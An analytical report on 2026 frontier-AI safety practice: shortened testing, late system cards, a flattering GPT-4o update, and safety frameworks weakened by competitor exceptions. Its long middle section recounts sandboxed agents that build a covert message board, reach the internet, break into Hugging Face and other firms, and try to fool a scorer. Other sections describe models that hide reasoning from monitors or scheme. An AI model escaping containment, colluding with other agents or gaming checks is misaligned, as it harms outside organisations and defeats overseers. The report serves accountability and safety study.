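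A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that they were done within one week. This person thought the work was sufficient but said the schedule was "squeezed" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had held back some of the model's audio and video features for further safety work.

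In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal gave a likely reason for the deadline. Its sources said executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. The sources also said that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed.

In its system card, published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as just inside the "medium" level. The company's rules at the time allowed it to release models rated medium. More time might have changed the rating before the launch, but it probably would not have stopped the release.

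Competition explains this case better than ordinary error does. OpenAI set the launch date before it had the test results, and it seems to have chosen that date because of a rival's event. Some of the trouble may also have come from inexperience, because OpenAI was using the new tests for the first time. But its leaders did not allow more time for testing, even though inexperience was a reason to do so.

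### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that what had happened with GPT-4o was becoming normal at OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the company's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had only days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, a few days after the article appeared. One person testing o3 said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

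Testers of GPT-4 had about six months before its release in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The article also described a less visible shortcut, where companies test an earlier snapshot of a model and release a later one.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster, and that the snapshots it tested were "basically identical" to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". METR, a nonprofit that tested o3 before its release, gave the complaint some independent support by saying it had done its testing in a relatively short time.

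Automation could reasonably make up for shorter testing periods in principle, but it would have to speed up testing a great deal. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw each day and need 60 days on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in 180 days, but only an 11% chance in seven. If automation made each day five times as productive, a week of testing would equal 35 days at the old rate, and the chance would rise to 44%. To match 180 days of work in one week, testing would have to become about 26 times as fast.

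An increase of that size is easy to believe for questions that a computer can ask and mark by itself, but harder to believe for flaws that a tester finds by noticing something odd and investigating it for weeks. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much of its testing is of each type.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the shorter schedules. This is plausible because OpenAI had few close rivals when it tested GPT-4 and several by the time it tested o3. But OpenAI had also grown, automated some of its work and started to release models more often, which could also explain the change. There is good evidence that the schedules became shorter, but the evidence that competition was the cause comes mainly from people who were unhappy about the change.

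### Models released without a report

Three frontier developers also released models in 2025 with a late system card or none at all. GPT-4o had set a precedent:

| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024, about 12 weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025, about 3 weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, about 6 weeks later |

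Google told the technology outlet TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". The label did little to limit public access, since Google let users of its free app try the model within days.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. Of the cases, this is the weakest evidence of haste, because OpenAI already offered more capable models and could have published a card later if it had merely run out of time.

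xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, also criticised the company in public. Both worked for competitors, though their complaint was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

A missing card is therefore weak evidence that a test was skipped. It does keep outsiders from noticing gaps in the tests while there is still time to object. Competition may help explain the delays, because a team that finishes its tests just before launch has no time to write them up. But even a company without rivals might publish late if nobody required it to publish on time.

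Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played. The law does not require developers to say how long the testing took.

### Good scores and a bad feeling

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The model praised poor ideas, reinforced users' doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

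OpenAI had run its usual tests. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impressions against favourable results. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. It also traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, since people tend to reward answers that please them.

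Much of this was ordinary error, as OpenAI lacked a test it needed and trusted the results it had. No rival's launch seems to have set the date, but competition for users may have mattered. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had favoured this version partly because it made people more likely to return to ChatGPT. A company that judges its models by how often people return will tend to excuse flattery, even if it has months to test. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build the missing test or had given the testers' doubts more weight. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

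No developer is publicly known to have released a frontier model after it clearly failed a test for catastrophic danger. Inconclusive results are more common. Outside testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and the company released it with monitoring and limits on its use for cyberattacks. Competition may affect release decisions most in such cases, because a company that might wait if it had no rivals has a strong incentive to release when one is a month behind.

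### Time pressure in 2026

Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that staff had used the model to debug the software for testing it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure", and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic did not say what had caused the time pressure. It released the model on 5 February, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

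Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview is harder to classify, because it was short but also an added check. Its length suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to keep a very useful model from its own staff for more than a day.

By November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that their companies' newest internal models might already be too powerful to release safely, and that executives might put commercial success first, according to an Axios report summarised by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. The report was based on conversations with more than 20 people familiar with the companies. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and that responsible development had to start during training.

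These fears deserve attention because the employees can see results that outsiders cannot. But the fears are still predictions about what managers would do with models they had not yet released. The report is evidence of distrust within the companies more than of another shortened test.

Some of the pressure comes from the money already committed. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. She points out that developers have to outpace their competitors to make a profit on their share of that spending. Optimists in her article expect legal liability to counter this pressure.

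### Tests that can no longer measure the model

Models can now exceed the range that METR's best-known test measures reliably. METR gives a model many software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

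METR's collection has few tasks long enough that the strongest models fail them, so METR can tell from a high score that a model is very capable, but not how capable. Running the same tasks for another month would not help, because METR needs longer tasks, and those are slow to make. Each attempt by an expert at a 40-hour task takes a full working week, and METR needs several attempts at many such tasks to get a dependable figure.

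Other tests become less informative because the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI systems, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It had received the model less than two weeks before the release, which left no time to build a better test.

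OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning. So when a monitor reads that reasoning and finds nothing wrong, the result is weaker evidence of good behavior than it was a year ago.

Many models now also work in groups, and tests of one model at a time can miss how a group behaves. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, makes this point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026). His research found that the size of a group of AI agents can change its behavior. In the same collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns against training a model until it passes the test that exposed a problem. The model may learn to pass while keeping the underlying fault, and the developer will have spoiled a useful test.

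Better tests will still miss some abilities, because millions of customers will try things that no test team thought of. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that it may discover a model's new capabilities only after release.

Competition is only an indirect cause of these problems. Any developer's models would eventually outgrow its tests if they became this capable, even without competitors. But competition makes models improve faster, and testers don't improve at the same rate. A rule requiring three months of testing before each release would do little good unless testers spent the time making new tests instead of repeating ones the model could recognise.

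### Launches that waited

Developers have also given up sales to test a model for longer or to limit who could use it. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public but let government bodies and other outsiders test it. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger internal model, Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

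Outside testing has sometimes led developers to change a model before release. In 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. The testing caught the problem before release, but the evidence that it was fixed comes mostly from Anthropic.

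These cases show that competition does not always prevent restraint. They also suggest that restraint is easier at some stages than at others. A company that withholds a model from customers loses revenue, but it can still use the model to write code and build the next one, so it does not necessarily fall behind its competitors. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly when it held back Model 2. A smaller release may even help a company keep up, because serving customers takes up computing power that researchers could use.

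The published cases are also a poor sample. Unhappy employees leak the rushed launches, and companies announce the delays that reflect well on them. Outsiders cannot count the routine launches that get neither kind of publicity, so they cannot tell what share of models had too little testing.

### What the companies could publish

Developers could answer much of the question by reporting a few dates for every model: when they chose the launch date, when each group of testers received the model, and when the last result came in. They could also report which snapshot each group received, how many hours experts spent on testing, any planned tests they dropped, and any result that delayed the launch. Few of these facts would help a competitor once the model was out.

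Researchers could compare launches by the same developer. Competition would be the likely cause if testing was shortened mainly when a rival was about to release something, but automation or habit would be a better explanation if it was shortened just as much at other times. Counting the flaws found after each release would help show whether shorter tests missed more or were only more efficient.

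The companies would have to agree on what counts as testing, or each could choose the definition that made it look most careful. An independent observer could also keep the record of testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would be able to see when testing started and whether the company had already set a launch date.

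## What went wrong when models ran before their safeguards were ready

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack, hundreds of copies of them broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed break-ins by their own models, also during tests.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model that works by itself and can use tools) has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these probably have no solution.

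OpenAI wanted to find out the most its models could do, so it switched off several safeguards that customers' versions have, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Instead, it relied on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from other agents.

The isolation had been failing since May, when OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI's technical report begins with an agent that got a spreadsheet task on 8 May and could not reach the files it needed. It spent a long time looking for another way to get them, and tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message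 board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet.

Training probably strengthened these habits. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. As the run went on, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased. Some of this behaviour earned a reward. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got access to the original anyway and copied it. It received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely.

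| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
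| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
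| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

After the attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

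The impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary of the report that the agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task. They could have submitted the resulting flags and received full marks. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so this work could not have improved their results.

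On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents left other projects to join an attack on the company. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, not for the answers to their tasks. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. The difference matters because an agent looking only for an answer has a reason to stop once it finds one. Many of these agents already had their answers but carried on because of a check that did not exist.

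The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined anyway. According to METR, they did so because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and because they generally tend to help other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

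The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

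OpenAI noticed its agents' activity eight days after the break-in began, and only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. It then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI told the public the next day, ten days after the break-in began and ten weeks after the first note.

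### Whether OpenAI was rushing

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One team had seen agents using the message board in May, and responders found it again in June. Yet the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board as a side effect. The tests resumed two days after the service went offline, but this quick restart is not evidence that OpenAI was worried about a launch date or a rival.

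There is better evidence that a missing check made a difference. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company has improved that system since the attack, partly by studying what happened, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

OpenAI says it turned safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to disable a classifier that blocks hacking, but not to disable monitoring, which can record what a model does without limiting it. The computing power that monitoring requires may have been a reason, in which case competition could have contributed indirectly. The clearer causes are the agents' conduct, the weak isolation and OpenAI's poor handling of the warnings.

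Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood investigated, which excluded the events in May, and it could remove confidential information from their report. METR says it marked every removal important to its conclusions. But the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

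### Break-ins by other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The break-ins were possible because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online, but they also resulted from the models' own conduct.

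CyberScoop identifies the partner as a company called Irregular and reports that the three incidents involved six test runs. That is about one in every 23,500 runs Anthropic reviewed. Most of the other runs probably had no open connection, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would misuse one.

Irregular was also testing Meta's Muse model when a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet, where it hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A testing partner's mistakes can therefore affect every developer that uses it.

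Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its abilities. The model's conduct is the clearest cause, though it must also have had internet access. Google disclosed the attacks on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Other developers might have checked their own tests sooner if Google had told them in May. The main known harm in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases is unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

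Some incidents are hard to trace to a developer. In September, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research laboratory, saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. When the developer is unclear, a victim may not know which company could stop the agents.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the models themselves during its hacking tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's because an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

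The public evidence suggests that misconfiguration and the models' behavior explain these cases better than haste does. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it.

### When only customers get the safeguards

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also said in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that published tests may not reflect how developers have used the models. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, lacked the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they broke into other companies' systems.

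After the attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with those safeguards in place, using the same instructions and supporting software as ChatGPT. The models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their tasks fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A customer's version of GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably much safer than the version in the July tests, even though both use the same underlying model.

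But flaws can still reach the public, because a small failure rate can produce many failures when a model is widely used. If a model behaved dangerously in 1% of its runs without safeguards and 0.01% with them, a million runs with safeguards would still produce 100 dangerous ones on average. A user who got around the safeguards could also bring out behaviour that they normally prevent.

OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking abilities soon. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose which safeguards to run with it, so OpenAI's extra protections for ChatGPT wouldn't prevent its misuse. A hacker could also direct the model to act, without waiting for it to misbehave.

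Since July, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The July agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A 30-minute response could therefore have limited the damage if the monitor had raised an alert and staff had taken it seriously.

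The new protections did not prevent another escape. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed one in late September and paused training for the second time in three months.

### If someone steals the model

If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would lose all control over that copy. The thief could run it without monitoring, change it with further training, and keep using it after the developer had switched off its own copy. A developer that delayed a release to improve its safeguards would still have to protect the finished model from theft.

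Anthropic seems to have taken this danger seriously before its November announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's October prospectus mentioned delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. That is some evidence that Anthropic did not consider its existing protection good enough for the next model.

The July incident showed that the danger can also come from inside a company. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached passwords and keys for its cloud systems. Such access might help a thief steal a model, or help a model copy itself without authorisation. OpenAI later moved the weights of the main model in the attack to restricted storage and encrypted them.

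### Less time to check each generation

If AI helps developers build the next model sooner, people have less time to check the current one. Suppose a thorough check takes 60 days and a developer finishes a new generation every 180 days. If AI halves that interval to 90 days, the check takes up two-thirds of it. If the interval halves again, to 45 days, the next generation is ready before the check is over. Amodei proposes waiting periods to prevent this.

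There is some evidence that AI is taking over more of the work of AI development. Anthropic reported in September that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

Anthropic did not find that its pace of progress had doubled in a sustained way, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

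METR's later estimate of a doubled pace, reported by WPXI, doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding, because it covers only well-specified tasks. Claude can also speed up research that people lead, which the 26% figure doesn't include.

These measurements are still quite weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other problems, it relied on a survey with a small sample and overly broad questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

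On 28 September, Chan and his co-authors published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development and cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement. His co-authors included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which shows that people inside the leading companies share the concern. But the paper is about a future risk, and the co-authors' agreement does not establish how likely it is.

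Checking a model may also require help from AI. METR and Redwood had more than a thousand very long records of agents' work to analyse in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, often accepted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have made their conduct seem less deceptive than it was. The investigators didn't catch it lying but could not rule that out. They also said they could not have investigated on this scale in six days without AI.

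If developers produce models faster, investigators will probably have to rely more on AI to keep up. That could work well if the AI is trustworthy, but otherwise the same flaw could affect both a model and the system that checks it.

### From a small incident to a catastrophe

Amodei warned in September that a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet within six to 12 months. This is a forecast of what might become possible, not what will probably happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step from a local failure to a worldwide catastrophe needs its own evidence. The July attack is much better evidence for some steps than for others.

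Before a swarm could take over much of the internet, it would need to be much more capable than the one in July. Those agents found several previously unknown software flaws and divided the work among themselves, but they also interfered with one another, ignored requests to pause and misunderstood the test they were trying to pass. A swarm would have to defeat many organisations with different systems, and some of those organisations would be using AI to defend themselves.

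The more capable models would also have to retain similar behavioural flaws. OpenAI now trains its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If this works, a more capable model could be less likely to start an attack. The training may fail in situations it did not cover, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would not need to be hostile to people to seek more resources, and the same is true of a swarm. In July, some agents stopped their own tasks and began to collect passwords, information and access that might help the group. This is limited evidence, because the agents had impossible tasks and OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and collaborate.

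To keep a botnet going after their developer tried to stop them, the agents would need either malicious software that could work without the model or computers outside the developer's control that could run the model. In July they depended on OpenAI's computers, and activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. They did leave behind keys and code from their attack, and a week later agents running a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

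Finally, several defences would have to fail together. If three independent defences each failed 10% of the time, all three would fail once in 1,000 attempts. But if a shared weakness disabled all three in 2% of attempts, while each still failed 10% of the time overall, all three would fail about once in 50 attempts, or 20 times as often. In July, the same internal service gave the agents a place to communicate and a way to reach the internet. Separating such functions could make a larger attack much less likely.

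Even the botnet Amodei describes would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be terrible, but it is less than 1% of annual world economic output. For the harm to become permanent, the attack would have to spread to systems people need to survive, such as power and food supplies. People would also have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. The incidents of 2026 provide almost no evidence about those later steps.

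## Whether developers keep their own promises to stop

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work, although no law required it. Both companies have safety frameworks, their own written rules on when to stop, but by February 2026 both had added exceptions that apply if a rival does not stop too.

### How the promise works

A safety framework pairs a capability threshold with a safeguard. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The safeguards might be filters that block such requests and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights. If a new model crosses the threshold before those safeguards are ready, the developer stops until it has finished them.

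Whether a developer has to stop training or releasing a model depends on the danger. Filters make a model safer to release, but they don't protect against a thief who has copied the weights. Weak security may therefore be a reason to stop training, even if nobody plans to release the model soon.

The developer makes all the important judgements itself. It sets the threshold, tests the model, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company updates it and approves the changes.

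*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have involved rivals as well. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work, and other developers would hear of the result and pause related work. They would all resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. The simplest version would be voluntary and depend on public pressure. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary too, but no developer is known to have stopped merely because a rival had.

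### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter rules at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to meet the rules. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

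In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the agreement set no penalty for breaking it.

Anthropic widened its exception that October. A footnote in the revised policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

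The policy faced a test in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. It released the model under the stricter rules of its third safety level, but about a week earlier it had narrowed the security rule for that level. As Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out at the time, Anthropic no longer had to protect model weights against employees who already had access to the systems that process them. It is unclear whether the old wording would have forced a delay.

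Other developers added exceptions too. Google's February 2025 framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements in a risk area if a rival releases a system with comparable dangers and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and, to avoid a race to the bottom, stay more protective than the rival.

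OpenAI's exception assumes that another dangerous model adds little risk once a similar one is available, which is only partly true. If a rival's safeguards stop 90% of attacks, OpenAI's stop 99%, and the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 10.9% of the time. If OpenAI then lowers its figure to 91%, which is still better than its rival's, the attacker succeeds 18.1% of the time. The change would be harmless only if the attacks that got past OpenAI's safeguards also got past the rival's. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out a change that large, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met.

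### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company opened Mythos Preview to its own staff. In this version, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Instead, it would publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

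Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also thought that a single company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments.

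A weaker promise remained in an appendix to the policy, which is quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post about how a future pause might unfold. If Anthropic has a lead but no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The duty ends once Anthropic has made that argument or used up its lead.

A company that pauses only while it is ahead could resume before its safety work is done. With a three-month lead and five months of work to do, it could pause for three months, lose its lead and resume with two months of work left. Anthropic also has to estimate its own lead, and Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at no more than a few months.

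A serious argument for the change is that stopping alone could make a good outcome less likely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic also has an even chance of developing it first, the overall chance is 70%. That falls to 60% if Anthropic stops and its rivals don't.

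A short delay can still make sense on these numbers. A delay that cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40% would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good result with Anthropic's own AI from 80% to more than 85%. But the argument depends on the belief that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals. If every developer had the same chance of a good result, Anthropic could stop without making the world any less safe.

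Amodei separately promised to stop if safe AI proved impossible, but he set no test for that condition, so it would be very hard to tell whether Anthropic had broken the promise.

### OpenAI's stops in August and September

OpenAI began stopping work immediately after it learned of the Hugging Face attack. According to its August account, OpenAI paused using frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

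The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said that if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level. It let some Astra training and evaluation continue under new security requirements and kept a significant number of other jobs on hold until they met those requirements.

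OpenAI arguably kept its promise, because it did specify safeguards, but it was deciding what the threshold required while its model was reaching that threshold. By 18 August, the company was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could make the rules stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover training as well as release, but it also shows how easily a developer can change a rule just when it begins to matter.

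The August safeguards failed on 20 September, 23 days after the largest RL run restarted, when an agent in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

That pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that RL and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The pause therefore began on the day of the escape, a much faster response than in July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice what its agents were doing. But OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think its most capable models were still paused.

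OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

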